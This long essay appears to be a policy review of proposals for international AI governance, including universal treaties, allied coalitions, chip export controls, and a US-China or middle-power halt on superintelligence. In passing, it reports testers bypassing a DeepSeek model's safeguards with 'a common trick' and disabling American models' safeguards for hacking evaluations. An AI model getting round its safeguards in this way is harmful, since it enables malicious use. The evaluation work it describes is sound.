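A neglected part of the NPT deals with this difficulty. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The treaty forbids non-nuclear states to own the devices for this, because they are also bombs. Article V instead says that these states should receive the benefits of such explosions as a service, at a price that excludes research and development costs. Peaceful explosions fell out of favour and the service was never set up, but the arrangement would suit AI fairly well. Frontier developers could let a hospital in Nairobi use their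 best model over the internet at a low price, while keeping the weights in a guarded data centre.

Several AI proposals offer some benefit in return for restraint. The nuclear-analogy review describes an "NPT+", from Emery-Xu and colleagues, which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules on its use and share the gains. *International Agreements on AI Safety* adds that sharing might appeal even to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The chip restrictions proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* resemble the NPT's trade rule more closely.

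But access to someone else's model may not be enough. In Geneva, the Group of 77 said the next divide would be over the capacity to develop, govern and adapt the technology. A government that rents its AI from an American company has little of that capacity, and the company or the US government could cut it off. A government given chips and training could do more, but it would also be closer to building its own dangerous model. The nuclear bargain had the same flaw, since a country that learns to enrich uranium for reactors has learned much of what it needs for a bomb.

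### Consensus, delay and enforcement

Critics of UN negotiations expect the most reluctant government to set the terms. Chatham House warns that consensus bargaining pushes texts towards the weakest terms that every party will accept, and notes that critics have said this of the Global Digital Compact. Some governments may not want a strong text at all. Natorski finds that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, among others, have consistently opposed the General Assembly's AI resolutions, and that the UN's work on AI has produced relatively few concrete results.

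The NPT's review conferences show how requiring consensus can prevent agreement. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks reviewing the treaty and failed to agree on an eight-page document, the third such failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a passage saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the passage. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia blocked agreement in 2022, as the United States had in 2015. Every obligation in the treaty remains in force despite these failures, but the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the latest one "disastrous" for the system.

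Universal membership doesn't require consensus. The General Assembly outvoted the United States to appoint its AI panel, and treaty negotiators can also adopt a text by majority vote. But if they outvote the United States, it can ignore the resulting text.

A treaty open to every state can give its members unequal votes and duties. Any amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Britain can therefore veto a change, unlike a small state that isn't on the board. An AI treaty could require every party to report large data centres and ban unlicensed training, but limit inspections of training runs to parties with frontier developers. Duties would then increase with capability, the reverse of the NPT's arrangement. That might be easier to defend to the Group of 77, but persuading the leading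 powers to accept the heavier duties would be much harder.

Smaller groups can also work inside the UN process. Chatham House suggests that coalitions could agree on standards for particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes, and offer them to everyone else. That would help with technical rules, but a group that agreed to limit its own AI training would still have to worry about states that had not.

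Delay may be the more serious problem. Thirteen years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the NPT's entry into force. Governments spent a decade negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan raises this case as an objection to his own position and concludes that governments should start designing verification early. But the UN's scientific panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, according to Tanner and colleagues. At that pace, the tasks would be between 11 and 64 times larger after the 24 months that Camelli and de Mooij allow for their text to reach the General Assembly. The Global Dialogue, where the drafting would start, has no regular UN budget of its own and currently has a mandate for only one more meeting.

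Enforcement is weak as well. The NPT contains no penalties. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear states each have a veto. The United States and China could use the same veto to protect themselves if an AI agency reported them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that many international bodies lack direct powers of enforcement, so this weakness isn't limited to universal ones. A small group would also have to rely on its members' willingness to punish cheating.

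### American opposition

The United States currently rejects global governance of AI. Its delegate told the General Assembly in February 2026 that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Eight days later, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejects such governance, as AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. If every UN member except the United States joined a treaty, it would cover at most about 28% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate.

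In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that America gains security and wealth from leading in AI, and that if it accepted binding limits, authoritarian rivals would cheat and use the time to catch up. They also doubt that anyone could detect the cheating. In their view, nuclear monitoring works because the key components are scarce, expensive or bulky, whereas checking an AI developer would probably require deep access to its models, data and code, which no government or company would allow.

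The claim that neither side will hand over its code is probably right. Chatham House also thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. Inspecting chips and data centres would be less intrusive but would reveal less about what the computers were doing. The claim that advanced training will soon be too cheap for a treaty to control looks weaker. Matching last year's model does get cheaper, but Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future frontier run could need $100 billion in capital. Few organisations could raise that much, especially without being noticed.

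McBride and Thierer object to binding limits on American AI, however many countries sign. The Trump administration has avoided such limits at home as well. Its June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government early access to new models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Supporters of universality can fairly reply that the same resistance would block a small binding agreement too, and that an open treaty would let a later administration join. But France and China took 22 years to join the NPT, and an AI treaty without the United States for that long would be close to useless.

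### What supporters would have to show

Much of the case for wide membership depends on whether it would make the United States and China more willing to accept inspection. It might, if China would admit inspectors from a UN agency but not from the United States, or if pressure from a hundred governments made refusal embarrassing. Neither country has given much sign of this so far. Supporters also need to find something developing countries would accept in return for restraint that would not help them build the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.

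Supporters of an agreement open to every state would have to show that the states outside a small coalition will matter soon enough to justify the time it takes to bring them in. If only a handful of countries can train dangerous models for the next decade, the others could join later with little added risk. The case for starting with everyone is much stronger if chips, stolen weights or cheaper training methods are likely to reach dozens of countries before a smaller agreement could expand to include them.

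## The case for starting with allied democracies

Allied governments could agree on rules while a universal treaty was still in its first round of talks. They already share intelligence and weapons, and together they control the supply of advanced chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the best-known plan of this kind, the one Ryan criticised, on 10 June 2026.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", which he expects to join readily. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. He doesn't name the countries or describe a treaty text, voting rule or inspection body.

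Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to expand and tighten its controls on sales to China, and its allies to match them. Members would also defend each other with AI, pool the intelligence they gather with it, and help one another cope with job losses. They could align their drug approval rules so that patients get AI-assisted medicines sooner.

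Amodei wants members to coordinate several domestic policies. Independent testers would examine any model trained above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay, mainly for the US government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

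Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Amodei suggests, for example, giving a court or legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons.

Amodei is firmer about repression than about testing. He says members "should have to" reject repression, but on testing he says only that national policies would work better if governments coordinated them. He does not say clearly whether a country without the power to block a dangerous model could join. The tests would come before release rather than before training. He accepts that tougher rules may become necessary if AI starts to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he does not propose them yet.

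The coalition would grow by steadily increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion. Countries with less in common with the founders could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. If that failed, Amodei argues, the democracies would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. The plan could therefore lead to a universal agreement or a lasting bloc.

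Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four weeks earlier, is mostly about the bloc. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, Chinese companies stay close behind by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic put the American lead in May at several months or more. It says that federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. In November, Washington announced restrictions aimed at the renting of chips abroad.

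Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict and would gain commercially if they fell behind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's figures against other sources, but it does not make the argument wrong.

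### An earlier design, Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, had already proposed a more detailed agreement among allies. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI on their own territory to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting either commitment, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

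A central body would write the safety standards and members would turn them into national law. International experts would carry out inspections, and members would review each other, as governments already do on money laundering. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

The democracies would form the core because they hold the technology, but O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the package. He wants developing countries to help shape it from the start, which answers part of Ryan's complaint that a coalition treats them as recipients. He also sees two weaknesses in his design. A country might collect chips or model weights as its share of the benefits and then leave, and members may regulate private companies honestly but go easy on AI that their own governments build for national security.

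*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further, proposing that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project. Members would have less need to inspect each other because they would be running the same computers.

### Shared values and shared tests

Supporters expect democracies to agree sooner because they want similar things from AI, though governments that agree AI should not serve tyranny can still disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a product. Their record so far is mixed. The European Union's AI Act already regulates the largest models and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, the same figure Anthropic chose. But Trump's executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement that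 most of their European allies endorsed.

The argument about trust has better evidence. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means handling information that a government would not show a rival, such as working methods of attack. Allies can do this testing together. A week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control fully, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see the most they could do. An American developer seems very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access.

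Trust between allies has limits too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government offices in allied countries, which had no warning. Anthropic has since put newer models on general sale, but its foreign customers now know that they can lose access suddenly.

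Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that smaller countries should negotiate guarantees of access. Such guarantees are a reason for allies to want a binding agreement with the United States instead of informal coordination. Similarly, O'Keefe thinks allies may want formal procedures for export controls to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

### Which allies make the chips

Allies have more influence over AI than their own AI companies would suggest, because no country makes an advanced chip alone. A company designs the chip, and a factory called a foundry prints the design onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data.

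| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Printing them | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as its main competitors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Making the extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
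| Supplying other equipment, materials and designs | Many specialised firms | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom and others |

In 2024 O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies held more than 90% of the chip supply chain's total value. More recently, Anthropic cited an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China has not obtained extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and cannot yet make the fast memory that AI chips need in large quantities. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. The ratio was already about seven to one in Epoch AI's October count, so tighter controls would mostly widen an existing lead.

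These figures support a coalition of particular countries rather than of democracies as such. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best machines to China, the support of twenty other democracies would not make up for it. Pax Silica recruits members for their role in supply chains, so it has admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies.

Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, and China claims it. An informal arrangement among allies could include Taiwanese officials much more easily than a UN treaty could. However, the coalition's most important factories would then be on the territory over which the United States and China are most likely to go to war.

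### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could at first resemble CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies created CoCom in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. By the end, its 17 members were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on common lists of restricted goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own export laws.

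CoCom decided by unanimity, so any member could stop another from selling a restricted item to the Soviet bloc. In practice this gave Washington a say over what European and Japanese companies could export, and the allies often resented it.

Companies and smugglers found ways around the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the equipment was a simpler type that needed no special permission, and the public learned of the sale only in 1987. Smugglers also sent goods through countries outside the group. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American computer that had been shipped through South Africa. Some Chinese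 buyers now obtain Nvidia servers through intermediaries in much the same way.

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the bloc it targeted had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and later grew to 42. China has never been a member. Wassenaar's members still agree by consensus on the lists of controlled goods, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom. If one government refuses to sell something sensitive, it tells the others, and any of them can make the sale instead.

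Russia's membership in Wassenaar did little visible damage while relations were good. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it came under heavy Western export controls but kept its vote on what the control lists should contain, and Western officials complained that it was blocking additions. In 2023, after talks with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment under their own laws, without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree.

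Russia was only partly responsible for the looser rules, since members had little reason to keep vetoing each other's sales once the Soviet Union was gone. But the consensus rule, a mere irritation among allies, became a serious problem once a target of the controls could use it. Amodei wants his coalition to admit countries that its founders do not fully trust, so the founders would need to settle the voting rules before those countries join.

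CoCom is also a precedent for only half of what Amodei and O'Keefe propose, because its members limited what they sold to the Soviet Union but not the weapons they built themselves. The United States kept improving its nuclear arsenal throughout CoCom's existence.

### Would a coalition speed up the race?

The main objection to an allied coalition is that China would respond by trying harder. *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), raised this objection to an earlier version of Amodei's plan, known as the "entente" strategy. That version called for democracies to gain an advantage by securing their supply chains, "scaling quickly" and slowing their adversaries. They would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them, until their opponents gave up competing. The 2026 essay drops the phrase "scaling quickly" but keeps most of the rest.

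Tegmark's argument depends on his prediction that companies will learn to build AI that matches humans at essentially every cognitive task before anyone learns to control it. Both sides would then lose as soon as either one built it, which is why he calls the competition a "suicide race". He adds that if the West pursues an entente, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He proposes that each country set safety standards that allow controllable AI tools and keep anything else off the market. The United States and China could then harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

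Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the premises of people who favour racing. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. If so, a rival about to lose has strong reasons to take desperate risks, and the leader has strong reasons to hurry. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it cannot be sure the other will. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

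If that is right, a coalition that announces that it intends to outcompete China destroys what both sides most need. But the argument applies only to governments that believe they could lose control of their AI. A government that expects to keep control will see an ordinary arms race and want to win it. The Trump administration talks as if it sees AI that way.

It is less clear that China is racing at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that, at least in public, Beijing does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They suspect that American technology companies have helped exaggerate the threat, and warn that China may start racing if Washington keeps insisting that it already is. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and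 that its main chip programmes began years before the American export controls. Both accounts could be accurate, since a country can want its own chip industry for reasons that have little to do with the West's AI policy, without putting everything into reaching superintelligence.

The risk of war adds to the objection. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, replied to the June essay that whoever is losing would have a reason to attack before the coalition gained a decisive advantage. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless, especially when many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that a race would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

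Chip controls could also get in the way of a later agreement with China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on chips that can help verify their own use. If China runs its AI on chips it designed and made itself, inspectors cannot count on safeguards built into Nvidia's chips. Ding allows that the controls may be worth this drawback, but criticizes Anthropic for not mentioning it.

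Events in November 2026 count somewhat against the objection that China would reject limits from a coalition designed to outcompete it. Trump and Xi went ahead with their Shenzhen meeting in the same week that Washington signed the San Francisco Declaration and tightened its chip controls. But their vague understanding on military AI is weak evidence that China would accept real limits from such a coalition.

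### What a lead would buy

Defenders of a coalition reply that a close race is more dangerous. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are only weeks behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluations. In US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

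Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead in AI can use part of its lead to work on safety, and can then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the leader will want to use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. They say it also assumes that China will stay passive while it loses, and that the people who control a monopoly on superintelligence will not use it against their own citizens.

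Another gap in the argument is that American companies race each other. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario, the world's leading laboratories in 2028 are all American. A two-year lead over China gives a laboratory no reason to wait if an American rival is two months behind. Developers will use that lead to be more cautious only if a domestic rule makes them all slow down together. Amodei's testing requirement might be such a rule, but it is not among the three recommendations in *2028*, which are to close the loopholes, stop the copying of American models and promote American exports.

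Nuclear history supports both sides of the argument about bargaining power. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Yet in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads, the two countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They went on to sign many more treaties while CoCom was still restricting Soviet imports. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) uses this record to argue that rivals can compete and cooperate at once. An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view from Anthropic on timing. It argues that a truce makes most sense when the contest is close, since both countries can then expect to get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power.

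How much a lead is worth also depends on how long the export controls have to work. Ding expects AI to change economies and armies over decades, as electricity did. On that schedule, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls might mainly have led it to do without American suppliers. If dangerous systems arrive in the next two or three years, the controls could matter a great deal. Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because people could lose control of an AI system before the technology is widely used.

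### Safety terms and terms for advantage

These proposals differ most in what they would offer a Chinese government that adopted strict AI safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would let it buy advanced chips. O'Keefe leaves the matter open, but warns that if China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, his scheme would be badly weakened without China's participation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democracies control access to its markets instead. Companies could sell AI services there if they met verifiable safety standards, so a developer outside the coalition could qualify by making its product safer.

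Amodei would ask more of China, because members would have to make their models safe and also give up AI-powered repression, which the Communist Party is unlikely to accept. Under the policies in *2028*, China would get no chips for adopting safety rules, since the controls are meant to keep it behind. Pax Silica doesn't set safety standards.

A safety agreement works better when a rival complies with it, while an alliance meant to keep its members ahead does worse when a rival catches up, even if the rival's systems are safe. A coalition that uses the same chip controls for both aims will struggle to convince Beijing that the safety rules are more than a pretext, and its members may disagree about when to lift the controls.

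The allies could write two agreements. One would cover testing methods, incident reports and limits on dangerous models, and any state that met its terms could join. The other would cover defence and the supply chain, and would stay closed. The United States kept safety and defence apart in one Cold War case. As Rendall and colleagues note, it told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have hurt Americans too. But the United States gave up little by doing so. If the safety agreement could not offer chips, it would lose the strongest inducement to join that either Amodei or O'Keefe has found.

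## The case for starting with the United States and China, or with middle powers

A coalition of allied democracies would leave out China, the country whose AI its members most want to restrain. Two proposals from late 2025 also start with a small group, but they don't choose members by alliance. One would start with the United States and China because they do nearly all the frontier training. The other would start with middle powers, which do almost none of it but would use their trade to make the two leaders stop. Both proposals aim to prevent superintelligence until people know how to control it, a much bigger demand than the pre-release tests in Amodei's plan.

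### A treaty run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025 four of its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. They propose a halt that could last for decades.

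The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. That is a tenth of the amount above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Developers would need supervision for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations, but could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them would have to stay below 10^23 calculations.

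Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around two years to perform the banned amount of computation, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, so its developer would not have to report it.

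An Executive Council would run all this, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. The two governments would appoint that body's head and pay its regular budget. They could later give seats to other states with enough power or enough influence over AI development.

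American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval on site for every supervised training run, anywhere in the world. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need permission from both the United States and China.

### Few states to amend it, many to obey it

The council could amend the treaty without asking the other parties. Those parties could send the council suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately for 30 days, after which both council members would have to approve the change.

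Scher and colleagues want so few states to control the text because AI changes quickly. If a new training method made a limit of 10^24 calculations far too high, two governments could lower it within weeks. A treaty that needed a hundred ratifications for each change might take years to amend, and the NPT's parties have never amended it. The two-state rule also makes the limits harder to relax, since a president who wanted to relax them would need the rival's consent, but either state could block tighter limits too.

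Scher and colleagues want as many states as possible to accept the limits because they see superintelligence as a weakest-link problem. They expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

Separating the two questions is a clever way to avoid the trade-off between broad membership and quick decisions, because most states would extend the treaty's coverage without gaining a veto. But Ryan's complaint about democracies writing rules for people they exclude would apply even more strongly here, because one of the two governments writing the rules is not a democracy.

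The NPT is a partial precedent for starting with the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and other governments won changes before the treaty opened for signature. A state joining MIRI's treaty would be bound by future amendments it had no power to reject, so many parliaments would probably refuse to ratify it.

A more serious weakness is that the council could not act against either of its founders. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil, and each could block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations, with full access to the technical body's data, and by offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. They would also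 let any party act alone on credible evidence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. An attack might be a believable threat against a small country, but it would be extremely dangerous to carry out against a nuclear power.

### What other states would gain by joining

Most of the incentives involve chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while exporters would normally have to refuse sales to non-members. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, even for members, because a state might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. The council would have to approve each transfer.

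Outsiders would lose access to AI chips, and exporters would need permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre processes since about 2011, and the rule would cover the processors in phones and many other ordinary products. Even a government with no interest in frontier AI would therefore have a strong reason to join.

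In a later article on states that stay out, MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes and that richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members could ban imports of AI services from outsiders, whose companies might otherwise undercut members' companies by skipping safety measures. MIRI accepts that even harmless outsiders would be a burden because someone would have to monitor them. Researchers could move to those countries, and a member state could secretly sponsor work in a country that inspectors cannot enter.

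Taiwan would have to cooperate without being a party to the agreement because of China's position on its status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already does something similar with nuclear technology. It considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

*The Closing Window* (2026) supports the idea that the two powers could each bring in their allies, but warns that the conditions for this might not last. More countries could become capable of frontier development, so an agreement would have to satisfy more governments. States could also become less clearly aligned with either power. The plan works best if most governments will follow Washington or Beijing. Some people propose starting with middle powers because they hope that most governments will follow neither.

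### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The United States and China have the authority to stop most frontier training, and no negotiation can have fewer than two parties. Their rivalry does not rule out inspection. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor designated missile factories for 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles leaving the gates. Under the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

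The Cold War treaties covered weapons that governments owned. Most frontier data centres belong to companies, which earn money from them and keep trade secrets and customers' data in them. The Cold War treaties also left each side with a large arsenal, whereas MIRI's treaty would end frontier development in both countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead.

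The treaty would also reverse American policy on chips, which is probably the best thing the draft offers China. Sales between parties would normally go ahead, so the United States would have to let China buy AI chips it now refuses to sell, in exchange for China letting inspectors monitor their use.

In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed only on a channel for AI incidents and, according to Bessent, on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they suggested building towards the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one of these measures. But it would also be useful to two governments that intend to keep racing, so agreeing to it does not show that either is moving towards a halt.

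If the leaders of the United States and China became frightened enough to stop their own AI companies, enforcing the halt elsewhere might be the easier part. *The Closing Window* makes this point about leaders who might hesitate to punish violators. A government that has accepted the losses from halting its own AI industry has a strong reason to stop others from taking advantage.

### An agreement without either power

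The middle-power agreement doesn't depend on the two leading countries becoming frightened. Its drafters had earlier modelled a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. They expected it to end with one country gaining lasting dominance over everyone else, people losing control of the technology, or the country falling behind starting a war. Middle powers could do little about these outcomes alone. They could ally with one superpower and hope that it won, kept control of its AI and then respected their independence, a strategy the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager".

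Under the proposal, middle powers would instead act together. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. They would also agree in advance on a list of dangerous kinds of AI research and a penalty for each. As an outside country went further down the list, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence on the grounds that the research was as threatening as an armed attack.

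Every member would impose each penalty at the same time. The target would know beforehand which penalties a given step would bring, and it would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group. Countries could escape the penalties by joining and accepting verification, for which the drafters suggest using MIRI's articles on training, chips and research. The two proposals are therefore compatible, because the middle-power plan is a way to pressure the United States and China into allowing the checks that MIRI's staff worked out.

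The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, governments could show that they were willing to take part, without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. The drafters hope the coalition would then grow, because each new member would make it more costly to stay out. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

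### Which countries could meet the thresholds

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, so signatories would need a combined output of about $25.3 trillion. They would also need a combined population of about 1.65 billion. The table assesses some possible groups using IMF figures for each economy and recent population estimates.

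| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.1% | about 5.5% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30.3% | about 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh | 7.6% | about 31% | No |
| EU and India | 21.3% | about 23% | Yes |
| G7 without the United States, plus India | 21.3% | about 23% | Yes |
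| India, Japan, UK, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Australia, Indonesia | 20.5% | about 29% | Yes, narrowly |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 34.2% | about 21% | Yes |

The thresholds are within reach. Seven countries could meet them, though no fewer, since the six largest economies after the United States and China have only 19.4% of world GDP between them. (The United States and China would also qualify as a pair, with about 43% of GDP and 21% of population.)

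America's rich allies have more than enough money but too few people. Adding India, which has over 17% of the world's population, would be enough to solve that problem. Without India, even the large group of rich allies in the table would have to recruit about four populous developing countries, and the Group of 77's record suggests that these countries would ask for technology and money in return.

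India has shown little interest in binding limits, and it has signed both of the main American supply-chain declarations. But it may be better placed than most to resist pressure. Drezner, in *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, doubts that Washington and Beijing will force every country to choose a side. Even Michael Beckley, the political scientist he is arguing with, thinks a few large middle powers such as India may keep more freedom.

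GDP and population are also poor measures of what a group could do to the AI industry. The Netherlands would add only about 1% of world GDP and a much smaller share of world population, but it would bring ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU and India together would control those machines, whereas the G7 countries with India would not. The nine-country group without the EU would have South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking materials. Requiring one or two of these supplier countries to join would make the penalties more credible than raising the GDP threshold would.

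A qualifying group would also have little in common except its fear of superintelligence. According to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, middle powers share no ideology or agenda, and their interests sometimes conflict. They can still form small coalitions for specific purposes. Stopping superintelligence is one such purpose, but it would be unusually expensive if it meant an embargo on the world's two largest economies.

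### Pressure on one member at a time

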